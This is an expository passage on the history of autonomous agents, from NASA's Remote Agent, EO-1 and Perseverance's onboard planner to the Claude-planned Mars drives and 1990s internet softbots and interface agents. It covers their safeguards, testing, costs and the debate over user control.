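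**The executive** carried out the plan by breaking each activity into smaller steps and finally into single commands, which it sent to the ordinary flight software. A traditional sequence issues the command "switch on" at a set time and moves on. The executive treated "on from two o'clock until three" as a condition to maintain, so if the device went off at half past two, the executive tried to switch it on again. It could also choose between several ways of doing the same thing. It had some freedom over when to start each activity, so a small delay would not necessarily ruin the plan.

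**Livingstone** worked out what state the hardware was in. Its model listed the modes that each component could be in, including faulty ones, and the readings to expect in each. Every switch, for example, had seven modes: on, off, popped on, popped off, stuck on, stuck off and unknown. The model included twelve switches, which alone could be in 7¹², or almost 14 billion, combinations of modes. If *m* is a list that assigns one mode to every component, then the diagnosis is

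*m*\* = the most probable *m* that is consistent with the model, the commands sent and the readings received

Livingstone searched for it by trying likely combinations first and using each contradiction to rule out others.

Suppose a switch sticks in one case out of 1,000 and a sensor fails in one case out of 100 (both figures are invented). The executive has commanded the camera to turn off, but a switch sensor and a current sensor both indicate that it is still on. A stuck switch would explain both readings, with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Two broken sensors would also explain them, but if sensors fail independently, the probability is only 1 in 10,000, so a stuck switch is the better diagnosis. If the current has fallen to zero and only the switch sensor still indicates "on", a broken switch sensor becomes the better diagnosis, because it explains everything with a probability of 1 in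 100.

This kind of reasoning can use very coarse readings. Livingstone needed to distinguish "some current" from "no current", and engineers could write a model at that level of detail before they knew exactly how the finished hardware would behave. The "unknown" mode covered faults that nobody had foreseen.

To find a repair, Livingstone searched the same model for the commands that would reach the state the executive had specified with the least effort. A repair to one device could disrupt another. On Deep Space 1, the motors that aimed the engine and those that aimed the solar panels communicated through the same electronics board, so restarting the board to fix the engine would also interrupt control of the panels.

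### One goal and a stuck camera

For its flight, Remote Agent had only two goals: to spend an hour a day determining the spacecraft's position, and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours.

The planner's model specified that finding the spacecraft's position required pictures of asteroids, which serve as landmarks. The model did not specify which asteroids, so the planner requested a list from AutoNav and scheduled a set of pictures of each one. The camera had to be on and pointed at the asteroid during each set, so the planner added a turn beforehand. The software that controlled the spacecraft's orientation provided an estimate of how long the turn would take. The planner scheduled the pictures for times when the engine was not firing and planned to switch the camera off when it was not in use.

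On 17 May 1999 the executive sent the command to switch the camera off, but readings showed that the camera was still on. Livingstone inferred a problem with the switch and recommended trying again, which the executive did several times. When no repair was left to try, the executive abandoned the rest of the plan, put the spacecraft into a quiet standby state and requested a new plan from the planner. The new plan assumed the camera would stay on and allowed for the extra power it would use. Following this plan, the spacecraft turned to the asteroids and took all the pictures.

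Nothing was wrong with the real camera. The team had fed the agent false readings, and its switching commands never reached the hardware. The project was concerned about how repeated switching would affect the camera's temperature, so the team kept the simulated fault active for all of this test. This gave the agent a problem to solve while preventing it from turning the camera off.

### From full-time control to a separate experiment

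The project originally planned for Remote Agent to control Deep Space 1 full time, and the agent's developers joined the spacecraft's flight software team in December 1995. In March 1997 the project abandoned that plan and adapted the flight software of another mission, Mars Pathfinder. Remote Agent became an experiment of at most six days.

In *Infusion of autonomy technology into space missions*, Aljabri, Bernard and colleagues (1998) drew lessons from the 16 months before this decision. They write that the project must be able to cope with missing features without endangering the launch date, and that the spacecraft must still accept traditional commands. People who run a spacecraft from Earth can finish some of their preparations after launch, but an agent that does their work needs its models on board much earlier. Deep Space 1 had only about two and a half years for development, and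 giving an agent full-time control would have made the launch depend on the project's least familiar piece of software.

Even after the cut, the launch slipped from July to October 1998. Flight International attributed this to late power electronics and an "ambitious" schedule for the flight software, and reported that NASA had to scrap its planned flybys of an asteroid, a comet and Mars. Remote Agent first ran with the actual flight software on a detailed spacecraft simulator in November, a month after the launch. Its developers might have done this sooner if they had still belonged to the flight team, but a launch that depended on them would have been at serious risk of further delay.

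A separate experiment could also fail without ending the mission. The spacecraft launched with a small program that connected the agent to the flight software and discarded any messages for the agent while it was off. The agent itself could be uploaded by radio later. A single command, from the ground or from the fault-protection software, would shut it down. Fault protection stayed active throughout, with its thresholds set so that the agent had the first chance to fix a problem. If the agent took too long, fault protection would stop it and handle the fault. In the cost model, these precautions reduced *L*, the harm from a mistake, but not *p*, the chance of making one.

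Bernard and colleagues report that of the agent's three parts, the planner made mission operators the least comfortable. Operators can tell from a timed sequence what the spacecraft will do at each moment, but they can't tell this from two goals given to a planner. This mattered because a command that is harmless at one time may be damaging at another. The developers therefore ran an identical planner on the ground, so that operators could see what the one in space was likely to do. They also let the agent work at several levels of autonomy, from following a list of commands to making all its own plans. The flight would begin with a 12-hour test of a plan made on Earth.

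As the flight approached, the project became less willing to change the software, even to correct known errors. The boards that reviewed changes rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. Each correction altered a program that had already passed many tests, and repeating those tests took a long time. The team managed only ten tests in four weeks on one of the best simulators. It was often safer to leave an error in place and avoid the situation that would trigger it.

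The planner was especially hard to test because a fault could force it to start again at any moment. Two days contain 172,800 seconds, too many starting times to try them all. The team picked out the times at which the form of the plan would change and ran 88 tests around them. They concluded that the planner would fail to find a plan in time at about 0.5% of possible starting times, and prepared a procedure in case that happened.

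### The flight of May 1999

The project had set aside three weeks for the experiment, starting on 10 May. Recovery from the fault of 6 May used up the first week, and the project took back the third to prepare for the spacecraft's July encounter with an asteroid. That left only the week of 17 May. The project skipped the 12-hour test and went straight to a two-day test in which the agent would make its own plans. Bernard and colleagues take this as a sign of the project's confidence in the agent after its work on the ground, though the lack of time must have played a part too.

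Confirmation that Remote Agent was in control reached Earth shortly after 11 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May. The people watching soon became worried, because a graph of the planner's progress showed it backtracking far more than it had in a rehearsal the day before, under what everyone thought were the same conditions. The spacecraft turned out to have a different asteroid file from the one used in the rehearsal, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem. It still produced a correct plan, which the developers counted in its favor, but it had also behaved in a way they could not at first explain, as skeptical operators had feared it would.

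After the stuck camera, the pictures and the start of the ion engine, a timing fault early on Tuesday morning caused the agent's executive to stop issuing commands, and it failed to shut down the engine. The spacecraft was in no danger. Operators spent part of the day gathering evidence before they ended the test. A backup command then stopped the engine. Rayman notes that the agent had issued this command when it turned the engine on. By then the team had met about 70% of its objectives.

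The developers quickly wrote a correction, and overnight they designed and tested a six-hour experiment to cover what was left. The project accepted the new experiment but rejected the correction as insufficiently tested. Ground tests suggested that the same fault was very unlikely to recur within six hours. On Friday 21 May the agent took control again and dealt with three more simulated failures.

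| Date | Simulated failure | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May | The camera was stuck on | Tried the switch several times, then made a new plan that left the camera on |
| 21 May | An electronics unit failed | Reactivated the unit |
| 21 May | A sensor failed | Identified the sensor as faulty, and not the device it measured |
| 21 May | A small thruster was stuck closed | Changed to a way of controlling the spacecraft that did not need that thruster |

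The thruster fault test was designed so that the spacecraft's orientation error would narrow the fault to two valves but not show which one was stuck. Livingstone did not need to identify the stuck valve, because the same change of control mode would work in either case.

There was also a problem on Friday. The agent never received confirmation of one of the steps for starting the ion engine, so it did not fire the engine. Rayman wrote at the time that the agent had correctly avoided sending the engine further commands. Bernard and colleagues are more critical, explaining that a lost message gave the agent a wrong estimate of the engine's state, which was fortunately harmless. Resending the readings at regular intervals would have prevented the error, but the team had decided that this was beyond the scope of the experiment.

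JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) reports that the two runs lasted 29 hours and six hours. It quotes Pandu Nayak, a deputy manager of the agent's development, as saying that without onboard planning, the ground team would have needed days to prepare the second run. People still had to choose that run's goals and failures and test it, but they did not have to write out each command.

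The 100% result means that the agent demonstrated every ability on a list, such as making a plan on board or responding to a failed component. The team chose the failures in advance and limited the agent to a few of the spacecraft's systems. The flight showed that an agent could plan and carry out the work of a cruising spacecraft and recover from several kinds of fault. It was far too short to show how often the agent would fail over a mission of several years, and a halt in the first 24 hours was not encouraging.

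### What the agent cost

Bernard and colleagues put the cost of developing Remote Agent at $8 million. The 1995 prototype cost $500,000, work during the period when the agent was meant to run the whole mission cost $4.5 million, and the experiment itself cost $3 million. More than half of the money went to a role the agent never had, although the experiment reused much of the software. Garret (2012), in *The Remote Agent Experiment*, values the spacecraft at $150 million. Garret, who worked on the agent, called it a technological success but "a political disaster", because it did not lead to the autonomous missions supposed to follow.

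The flight itself could not have repaid the $8 million, since 35 hours of control saved very little work and the developers had to watch throughout. On other missions, the savings would depend on how many operators the agent replaced. At the assumed $150,000 a year for each operator, an agent that replaced 20 people in a team of 200 would recover the $8 million in less than three years, while one that replaced five in a team of 20 would take more than ten. NASA wanted missions with small teams, and those had the least to gain from an agent built for one spacecraft.

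The developers proposed reusing the reasoning programs so that many missions would share the cost. The experiment gave this idea some support, since most of the high-level models written early in the project needed only small changes as engineers learned more about the hardware. But each new spacecraft would still need its own models, which took a great deal of expert work to write. Bernard and colleagues also accept that engineers would have to test the agent again for every new set of mission goals.

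## Spacecraft and rovers since 2003: what autonomy has returned

Four years after the Remote Agent controlled Deep Space 1 for 35 hours, NASA installed an agent on Earth Observing-1 (EO-1), a satellite that was already photographing the ground from low orbit. The agent, the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, searched the pictures for events that interested scientists, rearranged the satellite's schedule to photograph them again, and chose which data to send to Earth. Its planner stayed in use until 2017.

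### Choosing pictures in orbit

EO-1 was in low orbit, where signal delay is too short to require an agent, but a satellite there typically has only eight chances a day to communicate with the ground, as Tran, Chien and colleagues explain in *Safe Agents in Space*. If a volcano begins to erupt just after one of these contacts, people may have to wait about three hours to redirect the satellite, and they also have to work out the new commands. The radio link also carries limited data, and most pictures of a quiet volcano are not worth sending.

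In one early test, the agent was to photograph Prudhoe Bay in Alaska and copy the picture from the satellite's recorder into working memory. One program would sort the picture into snow, water, ice and land, and an hour later another would check for clouds. If the result passed a threshold scientists had chosen, the agent would request more pictures of the bay from its own planner.

The planner, CASPER, kept one schedule and repaired it as things changed, whereas the Remote Agent's planner produced each plan separately. When a new request arrived, CASPER listed the constraints the schedule now broke, changed the schedule to remove one conflict, and repeated this until none remained. For example, it could drop a low-priority picture if the satellite was running out of memory.

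Suppose a satellite photographs a volcano 100 times and catches an eruption in five of the pictures. Sending only those five uses a twentieth of the radio time needed to send them all. But if the agent misses an eruption, the picture that would reveal the mistake is never sent. Scientists could check for such mistakes by requesting a few of the rejected pictures at random, though this would use some of the radio time saved.

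It is unclear how much money the agent saved. *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024) lists EO-1 among the missions where automated planning on the ground reduced operations work, but it gives no amount. Tran and colleagues describe the agent's benefits only in general terms.

### Four chances to stop one bad command

Specialists in each part of the satellite listed ways the agent could damage it. For each danger, the team looked for a safeguard at four levels: the operators on the ground, the planner, the executive that turned the plan into commands, and the satellite's ordinary flight software. They built every safeguard they could with reasonable effort. Tran and colleagues give two examples.

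| Level | Danger: an instrument stays on too long and overheats | Danger: an instrument faces the sun |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Look for a switch-off command soon enough after each switch-on command | Check where the satellite points while instrument covers are open |
| Planner | Schedules switching on and switching off as a pair | Schedules turns only for times when the covers are closed |
| Executive | Times the instrument and switches it off if necessary | Refuses to start a turn while a cover is open |
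| Flight software | Shuts the instrument down | Puts the satellite into safe mode |

For the satellite's main spectral camera, "too long" meant more than 19 minutes. A small program, like the one on Deep Space 1, sat between the agent and the flight software and could block the agent's commands or shut the agent down.

If each of the four levels missed one dangerous command in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one such command in 10,000 would get past all four. Real safeguards are less independent, and here the planner and the executive both relied on models that engineers had written from the same documents. Errors in these models were the most common cause of problems in flight.

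Engineers had one good way to find such errors before the agent took over. EO-1 was already operating, so they could give the planner old requests and compare its commands with the ones people had sent. If two commands came out in a different order, that could mean the model lacked a constraint. The old commands partly served the same purpose as the test suite in Bun's rewrite. NASA then gave the agent more autonomy in phases, so that engineers could see how it behaved before they trusted it further.

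Tran and colleagues describe four occasions in 2004 and early 2005 when something went wrong. The first was the Prudhoe Bay test on 1 April 2004. A bug in the satellite's clock software made it look as if the copying step had failed, although the picture was ready. CASPER had already committed to the first image program and could not withdraw it, but the executive did not run it because the picture seemed to be missing. CASPER had time to remove the second program from the schedule. The agent analyzed nothing that day.

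The second, in July 2004, involved the radio. The executive's model required the transceiver to show the right voltage and current before it was switched on, but those readings are valid only once it is on. Testing had not revealed the mistake because the test equipment had no transceiver and supplied fixed "on" readings. The agent did not begin sending pictures, so operators had to start the transmission by hand. The agent was then supposed to erase every picture from the recorder, but it did not do that either, because the transmission had not succeeded.

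In January 2005 operators made an unscheduled contact with the satellite and switched on the transceiver themselves. CASPER's next planned contact began with switching the transceiver on. Its model allowed that step only if the transceiver was off, so CASPER deleted the contact from the schedule. In February the agent closed an instrument cover while the satellite was over Peru. Because the computer was busy, the agent failed to register that the cover had closed and sent the command again.

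In each case the agent acted on wrong information, and the result was a missed job or a harmless repetition. Tran and colleagues define safety as the health and continued operation of the spacecraft, and the safeguards did well by that standard. They were less effective at keeping the agent useful, because an agent that cancels its own contacts with the ground makes work for the people it is supposed to relieve. The engineers fixed two of the four problems by deleting the constraint that had caused them.

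### Why a plan made on Earth wastes time on Mars

The Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in February 2021, is much more complex and valuable than EO-1. For more than two years, people on Earth decided exactly when it would do everything. Since 5 October 2023, a program on the rover called the On Board Planner has made many of those decisions.

Plans from Earth had to be cautious. The rover must warm its motors and instruments before it uses them, and the time this takes depends on the weather. A drive may also run long. If one activity overruns its slot, the rover may have to cancel the next one and everything that depends on it. Planners therefore allowed enough time for each activity that this would happen in fewer than one plan in 100. Usually the activity finished early and the rover stood idle until the next start time. That wasted energy as well as time, because while the rover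 is awake it uses more power than its generator supplies.

An example with invented numbers shows why separate allowances are wasteful. Suppose four activities each take 60 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and their durations vary independently along a bell curve. To be 99% sure that one activity fits its slot, a planner must add 2.33 × 10, or about 23 minutes. Four such allowances total about 93 minutes. If each activity can instead start as soon as the last one ends, the total duration has a standard deviation of 10 × √4, or 20 minutes, because long and short activities partly cancel out. A shared allowance of about 47 minutes is then enough to be 99% sure that the whole sequence fits.

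On Mars, the On Board Planner allocates the rover's available time and energy. In a typical day described by Moffi and colleagues, people on Earth send a list of activities with the predicted duration and energy use of each. The rover warms up sooner than predicted, so it starts and finishes its drive early, then begins its science observations early. If time and energy remain after the required work, the rover does activities that the scientists marked as optional or sleeps to save its battery.

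The planner makes a new schedule when the rover wakes, when an activity fails or ends at an unexpected time, and at regular intervals. It runs about 16 times in an average sol, or Martian day. Between runs, a smaller program checks every second whether the next activity can start sooner or has to wait.

Reich and Chien (2025) estimate in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* that a modern phone has 50 times the computing power of the rover's computer, which the planner has to share with other essential programs. The planner therefore never backtracks to move an activity it has already scheduled. If it has scheduled a photograph for ten o'clock that could equally well be taken at two, and the next item on its list is a measurement possible only at ten, it leaves out the measurement. In return, a run should take less than 30 seconds, compared with 50 to 90 minutes for the Remote Agent's planner, and its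 developers have proved that every run ends. "This is not an optimal planner," write Moffi and colleagues, who accepted leaving some of the rover's time and energy unused.

The planner also has much less freedom than the Remote Agent, which chose its own activities. On Perseverance, people choose the activities and the planner schedules them. It also decides whether to do the optional ones. Scientists can fix the time of an observation if the timing matters.

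### How NASA came to trust the planner

Work on the planner began in 2016, and the team hoped to start using it within 90 days of the landing. They missed that target by more than two years, partly because the project suspended the work in 2020. The delay helped with testing, because by the time it began in earnest, people had already planned about 500 sols of the rover's work, and engineers could convert those plans into a form the planner accepted. According to Reich and Chien, this real experience replaced a formal program of randomized simulations, but those simulations would have been critical if the planner had been in charge from the landing.

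EO-1's engineers had mostly tested complete scenarios. The Perseverance team thought this was not enough, because an unexpected temperature or a late drive could change the schedule at almost any moment. They therefore mainly tested one ability at a time, such as waking the rover or sharing heat between two activities, first in quick simulations and finally on a full working copy of the rover. In the summer of 2023 they tried the basic functions three times on Mars. More than 150 staff took a course on the planner before it went into regular use.

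By 25 September 2025, the planner had run the rover for 656 sols, according to *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025). In that time the planner carried out 11,864 activities, and the rover drove 17.4 kilometers and drilled eight rock cores. One core, Sapphire Canyon, contains features that ancient microbes might have left. Scientists chose that rock, and the planner scheduled the work. The planner's first year produced 19 anomaly reports, but none made the team go back to the old method. The team did so only for a software update and for the weeks when the sun comes between Earth and Mars.

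### What the planner has gained

Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that the planner has raised the Perseverance rover's science productivity by more than 10%. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), who helped to develop the planner, write in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* that it has greatly reduced the rover's idle time. No second rover has covered the same ground without a planner, so any overall figure must come from comparing Perseverance's results with those from other periods or with an estimate of what the old method would have achieved.

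JPL's more detailed counts show that a gain of that size could come from optional activities. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols up to September 2025, Chien found that the rover had completed 96% of its optional activities, which added about 7.7% to the number of activities people had ordered outright. The analysis counts a short weather reading the same as a long observation.

Chien considers it more valuable that a rover that wastes less energy needs fewer breaks to recharge, each of which takes a sol. If it avoids one recharging sol in every eleven sols, it finishes in ten sols what would have taken eleven, a gain of 10% from that source alone. On two sols in the planner's first weeks, an attempt to collect a sample failed. Each time, the planner shut the rover down for the rest of the time set aside for the work, which saved nearly 40% of the battery's charge, and the team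 could try again the next sol.

The planner also lengthened some drives by using spare time and energy. By late 2024 this had added nearly 800 meters in total, and up to 75 meters to a single drive. Before the landing, mission planners had predicted that the software would shorten the main mission by about 70 sols, or about 7% of its planned length of one and a half Martian years (roughly 1,000 sols).

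The strongest argument for an agent on Deep Space 1 was that it might replace operators. Perseverance's planner is useful mostly because it gets more out of a rover that is already on Mars. In the cost model, this increases *B*, the benefit of having the work done. If running the rover cost, for example, $100 million a year, 10% more science would be worth about $10 million a year at the price NASA already pays for it.

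### Steering around rocks

Perseverance also does most of its own steering, because the signal delay rules out steering it from Earth. Its AutoNav software photographs the ground ahead, builds a three-dimensional map of the hazards and chooses a path around them while the rover keeps moving. NASA (2026) announced that by 11 October 2026 the rover had driven farther than any other vehicle on another world. Gough (2026) reports in *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* that it had covered 45.22 kilometers, just over the Opportunity rover's 45.16. Perseverance drove that far in five and a half years, compared with almost 15 for Opportunity.

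Perseverance is usually said to have driven about 90% of the way autonomously, against 5% for Opportunity and its twin Spirit. The 90% refers to driving in which the software evaluated the terrain, according to a paper quoted by IFLScience. *Roving on the Edge*, by Maimone, Verma and colleagues, reports that up to December 2025 the rover was free to steer around hazards for 75% of the distance and followed a path from Earth for 23%. AutoNav contributed to the record, but so did Perseverance's nuclear power source (Opportunity relied on sunlight) and an extra processor for its camera images.

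People set the software's limits. At first it would not climb slopes steeper than 16 degrees, and for two months in 2024 the ground was too steep or too rocky for the team to use it at all. The team raised the slope limit after simulations showed that the rover could handle steeper ground.

### Two drives planned with Claude

AutoNav can detect only what is near the rover, so people have to plan the general route. For 28 years human drivers have done this by marking waypoints, usually no more than 100 meters apart, on images of the terrain and sending the waypoints to the rover. A mistake can strand a rover permanently, as happened in 2009 when Spirit drove into a patch of sand.

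In December 2025 JPL gave this job to Anthropic's Claude for two drives along the rim of Jezero Crater. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) lists the inputs as high-resolution images from the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter and data on the ground's slope. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the engineers also supplied data and lessons from their years of driving the rover.

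Claude first identified the features that matter to a driver, such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. It then built a continuous path from ten-meter segments, critiqued its own route and revised the waypoints. Finally, it wrote the route as commands in Rover Markup Language, which NASA had developed for its earlier Mars rovers.

Before sending the commands to Mars, engineers ran them through JPL's digital twin, a simulated copy of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables, the readings by which the rover reports its position and condition. They also reviewed the route and made small changes. Where it passed through a narrow corridor, ground-level images showed the sand ripples on both sides more clearly than orbital images did, and the drivers divided that part of the route more finely than Claude had.

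Claude had not seen those ground-level pictures. JPL states that Claude worked from the same images and data as human planners, but according to Anthropic it lacked at least one kind of image that the human drivers used. The correction is therefore weak evidence of how well Claude reads terrain, but it shows why a reviewer with different information is more useful than one who looks at the same material again.

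Perseverance drove 210 meters on 8 December and 246 meters on 10 December, together about 1% of the distance it had covered by then. The rover also evaluated paths itself as it drove, so a slightly misplaced waypoint would not necessarily have caused an accident. Two successes under these conditions show that Claude can produce a usable route with support from a team of experts, but not how often it would produce a dangerous one.

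Anthropic, which has an interest in a favorable figure, says the engineers estimate that using Claude would halve planning time. That matters to JPL because the team that drives the rover and operates its arm has shrunk. Maimone and colleagues report that the team lost 25 people between September 2024 and December 2025, through layoffs, budget cuts and ordinary departures, and that the budget allowed it to replace only 40% of them.

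Even so, the saving could not justify skipping the checks. Suppose planning a route takes four hours at $100 an hour, and the rover is worth $2 billion (all three numbers are assumptions). Halving the planning time saves $200 per drive. An extra one-in-ten-million risk of losing the rover would cancel that saving, since $2 billion divided by ten million is also $200. Even two thousand drives, let alone two, would be too few to establish that the risk is that low. Faster planning might be worth more than the wages it saves if it let the rover make more drives, as Anthropic suggests, but the tolerable risk would still be tiny.

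### Why the language model stayed on Earth

In Feng and colleagues' levels of autonomy, JPL's engineers were approvers, because Claude did the planning and stopped for their permission. Claude also ran on Earth, where people had time to review its work. The first obstacle to running a language model of that kind on the rover is the main computer, which is very slow because it is built to survive radiation.

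Perseverance does carry one faster chip, a commercial Snapdragon processor that originally served its helicopter. The chip has no such protection, and Maimone and colleagues found at least 46 bits in its memory that can no longer hold a value reliably. Engineers have blocked off the faulty parts and now use the chip to locate the rover by comparing its surroundings with a map made from orbit. They accept the answer only if two runs place the rover within about ten centimeters of each other. On 2 February 2026 the first run failed and the next two agreed. A check like that works for a calculation with one right answer, but two language models, or two runs of the same one, may propose different routes that are both good.

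Language models may not be the right tool for planning in space. *AstroReason-Bench*, a set of space-planning problems published in January 2026, found that language-model agents did worse than specialized solvers, which are programs written for one kind of planning problem. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but solvers have other advantages. Engineers can analyze a solver, as the proof that the On Board Planner always finishes shows, and it can run on a computer far too small for a language model. Language models are more useful when the input is hard to put into a solver's terms, such as a picture of sand.

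Onboard planning is still rare, even with specialized software. Reich and Chien list four planners that flew before Perseverance's. Only EO-1's was in everyday use. The other three, including the Remote Agent, were demonstrations, one of which lasted 17 days. This short record supports the view that AI is not ready to fly a spacecraft alone, but the record is short partly because that view discourages missions from trying onboard planners.

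### More satellites than people can schedule

The argument for autonomy gets stronger as operators launch satellites in groups, or constellations. If a ground team contacts a single satellite in low orbit eight times a day, it has one contact every three hours. With fifty satellites, it has 400 contacts a day, or one about every three and a half minutes, and it can send new instructions at each one. The team's work can grow faster than the number of satellites, because the satellites have to share antennas and divide up the targets. If one detects smoke, another may be better placed to take the next picture.

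JPL is testing this kind of cooperation in the Federated Autonomous Measurement project, in which several spacecraft jointly observe events such as eruptions, floods and wildfires. Chien describes a demonstration that began flying in late 2024 and is planned to involve three years of work and up to 50 spacecraft and other instruments. A satellite can direct its own next observation, as EO-1 did, or alert others to an event it has detected. A false alarm in the network could redirect many satellites at once, instead of wasting the time of just one as it did on EO-1.

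## Gathering information on the internet: from softbots to research agents

In their 1995 survey of internet agents, Etzioni and Weld argue for giving internet searches to agents because the work is tedious. People can do it without help, so the reasons for using an agent on a spacecraft, distance and signal delay, don't apply. In direct manipulation, a person clicks, drags and drops to carry out each step of a task. This works well for a simple job such as printing a file, and for anything people enjoy. Etzioni and Weld allow that some people enjoy browsing the internet, but they think most would gladly give a competent agent the growing number of dull jobs, such as searching it. They quote the computer scientist Alan Kay, who wrote that "no one wants to spend hours looking through hundreds of networks".

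As evidence of demand, Etzioni and Weld point to the at least 1,500 information brokerages then in business in the United States, where human brokers looked things up for customers. Paying for a service is stronger evidence of demand than praising it in a survey. But customers weren't necessarily paying to avoid tedium. Brokers also knew which databases existed and how to query them, so many customers may have been paying for that skill.

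In 1995, search engines such as Lycos and WebCrawler scanned over a million documents and listed those that contained the user's keywords, but users still had to pick through many irrelevant results. The engines also missed information stored in databases, such as flight prices.

### How the softbot sent a memo

Etzioni and Weld's agent, the Internet Softbot, used the same commands a person would type in the Unix operating system. Some commands changed things, by sending mail or copying a file. Others only collected information, by listing the files in a folder or looking up a name in a directory. The user filled in a form, a program turned the form into a logical goal, and the planner chose the commands.

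In their 1994 article, Etzioni and Weld follow the request "Send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU" (Carnegie Mellon University). The user can add on the form that drafts should stay behind, so the goal becomes:

for every file *d*: if *d* is a memo about the budget and does not contain the word "draft", then Mitchell has received *d*

The softbot first has to identify Mitchell. It may have a record of one Mitchell at CMU, but there could be others, so it runs a command that lists everyone there with that surname and asks the user to choose if there are several. It also records that its list of CMU's Mitchells is now complete. Many AI programs of the time instead made the closed-world assumption, which treats anything missing from the program's records as false. A softbot that did so would send the memos to the only Mitchell in its records.

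Etzioni and Weld considered it both essential and dangerous for an agent to conclude that its information is complete. An agent can't say which flight is cheapest without treating its list of fares as complete, but it will be wrong if it does so too easily. After querying an airline reservation system, the softbot could conclude that it knew every fare between two cities, and then answer a later question about United Airlines fares without a second query. If it learned that fares had gone up, it withdrew the conclusion and checked again.

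Next the softbot needs Mitchell's email address, which it might get from a directory service called netfind. According to the softbot's library, netfind requires a person's first and last names and either a city or an institution, and returns the person's user name and computer. If the institution is missing, the softbot might search a bibliographic database for a technical report by that person, take the institution from the entry, and pass it to netfind. Finally the softbot chooses a suitable format and mails the memos.

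If the user had left out CMU, the softbot would have asked for Mitchell's workplace, city or field, because searching the whole internet for Mitchells would take too much effort. Etzioni and Weld found that partly specified requests worked best. A user who wanted to know when Etzioni logged in could ask the softbot to watch the computer-science machines at the University of Washington, without having to name the right one. The softbot then didn't have to watch every machine it could reach.

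### Why someone had to describe every source

The softbot could use a source only after a programmer had described it. These descriptions and other background knowledge about the internet made up about 30% of the softbot's code, compared with 25% for the planner. Programmers also had to write many rules to determine which options the planner tried first.

Describing a source for an agent was worthwhile only if people queried the source often enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a description takes a programmer five hours at $80 an hour, and each query then saves a user ten minutes, worth $5. It would take 80 queries to recover the $400 cost. A service for stock prices or parcel tracking would reach 80 quickly, but a small museum's website might never do so. Many tedious searches involve sources like the museum's website, which the user needs only once.

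The sources also had to return results in a fixed format. The softbot was fairly reliable because its descriptions of the sources specified exactly what each part of a result meant, but it could not extract a fact from a paragraph. Etzioni and Weld wanted the people who ran information services to describe the contents of those services in a formal language. That would have moved the work of writing descriptions to thousands of people who had little reason to do it.

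In *Database Learning for Software Agents*, Perkowitz and Etzioni (1994) proposed that the agent should learn the database descriptions. It would query an unfamiliar database, compare the replies with what it already knew, and form hypotheses about how the database was organized. For example, if it looked up a person whose phone number it knew and found that number third in the reply, it could guess that the third item was always a phone number. The method works only if the database contains some information the agent already has.

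### Agents that watch their users

The softbot mostly waited for requests. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory wanted agents that would learn their users' habits and offer help unasked. In a 1994 article quoted in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, Maes objected that direct manipulation makes the user start every task and monitor every event, which would not suit the growing number of untrained users. *Agents*, Brandeis University's lecture notes on the article, lists four ways an agent can learn what it needs: watching the user, receiving feedback, taking explicit instructions, and asking other agents.

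Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, describe how a mail agent of this kind decides what to do. It stores each message the user handles as a set of features, such as the sender and the words in the subject line, together with the user's action. When a new message arrives, the agent finds the most similar stored messages, say the nearest five, and predicts the action they favor. Its confidence in the prediction is

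confidence = (1 − (*d*₁/*n*₁) / (*d*₂/*n*₂)) × *n*/*N*

Here *N* is the number of stored messages the agent consults, and *n* is how many of them are reasonably close to the new one. The user took the predicted action on *n*₁ of these and some other action on *n*₂. The distances from the new message to the nearest message in each group are *d*₁ and *d*₂, respectively.

Suppose a newsletter arrives that is reasonably close to all five stored messages. The user filed four of them, the nearest at a distance of 0.2, and deleted one at a distance of 0.8. The agent's confidence in filing the newsletter is 1 − (0.2/4)/(0.8/1), or about 0.94. If the user had filed three, the nearest at 0.3, and deleted two, the nearest at 0.4, the confidence would be 1 − (0.3/3)/(0.4/2), or 0.5.

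The user sets two thresholds for each action. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggests the action. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acts without asking and adds the action to a report the user can inspect. With thresholds of 0.6 and 0.9, it would file the newsletter in the first case and do nothing in the second. Maes and Kozierok suggest a higher do-it threshold for actions that are harder to reverse. In the cost model, this means the agent needs more confidence when *L*, the harm from a mistake, is larger.

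This method works only if a user's behavior is repetitive and differs from other users' behavior. Sorting mail meets both conditions. When someone asks a question only once, the agent has no repeated behavior to learn from, so Maes's agents could not replace the softbot.

### Shneiderman's case for staying in control

Maes debated the future of agents twice in 1997 with Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland, who had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982. Shneiderman thought that people should control their software and take responsibility for what they do with it. The best argument for this in Shneiderman and Maes (1997), *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, is a chart of 4,700 young offenders that plotted their ages against the number of days officials took to decide on a treatment plan. Many cases had taken far longer than the 25 days the rules allowed. The chart also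 contained some odd lines that the researchers took for a bug. When they clicked on the lines, they found a group of young people from one county who had all come in on the same day, on the same drug charge. Nobody could have told an agent to look for this group, because they didn't know to ask about it.

Shneiderman also warned that people switch off automatic systems whose behavior they can't predict. Operators of aircraft and nuclear plants may do this in an emergency, when the system could have helped.

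Maes replied that people have limited attention, and that the web changes constantly and has no overall structure to chart. Better controls also don't make people want to do a job. Even with a perfect interface for repairing a car engine, Maes would rather leave the repair to a mechanic. One of Maes's projects, Kasbah, applied the same idea to selling second-hand goods. The owner of a CD could tell an agent to ask for $12, accept no less than $9 and take up to two months, and then leave the sale to the agent.

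By the end, Maes and Shneiderman held similar positions. Maes wanted agents to come with good visual controls so that users could bypass the agents, and she deliberately chose tasks in which mistakes did little harm, such as recommending web pages. Shneiderman accepted programs that learn, as long as they worked beneath a display that users could predict and control. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist, later set out principles for combining automation with direct manipulation, using a meeting scheduler called Lookout as the example.

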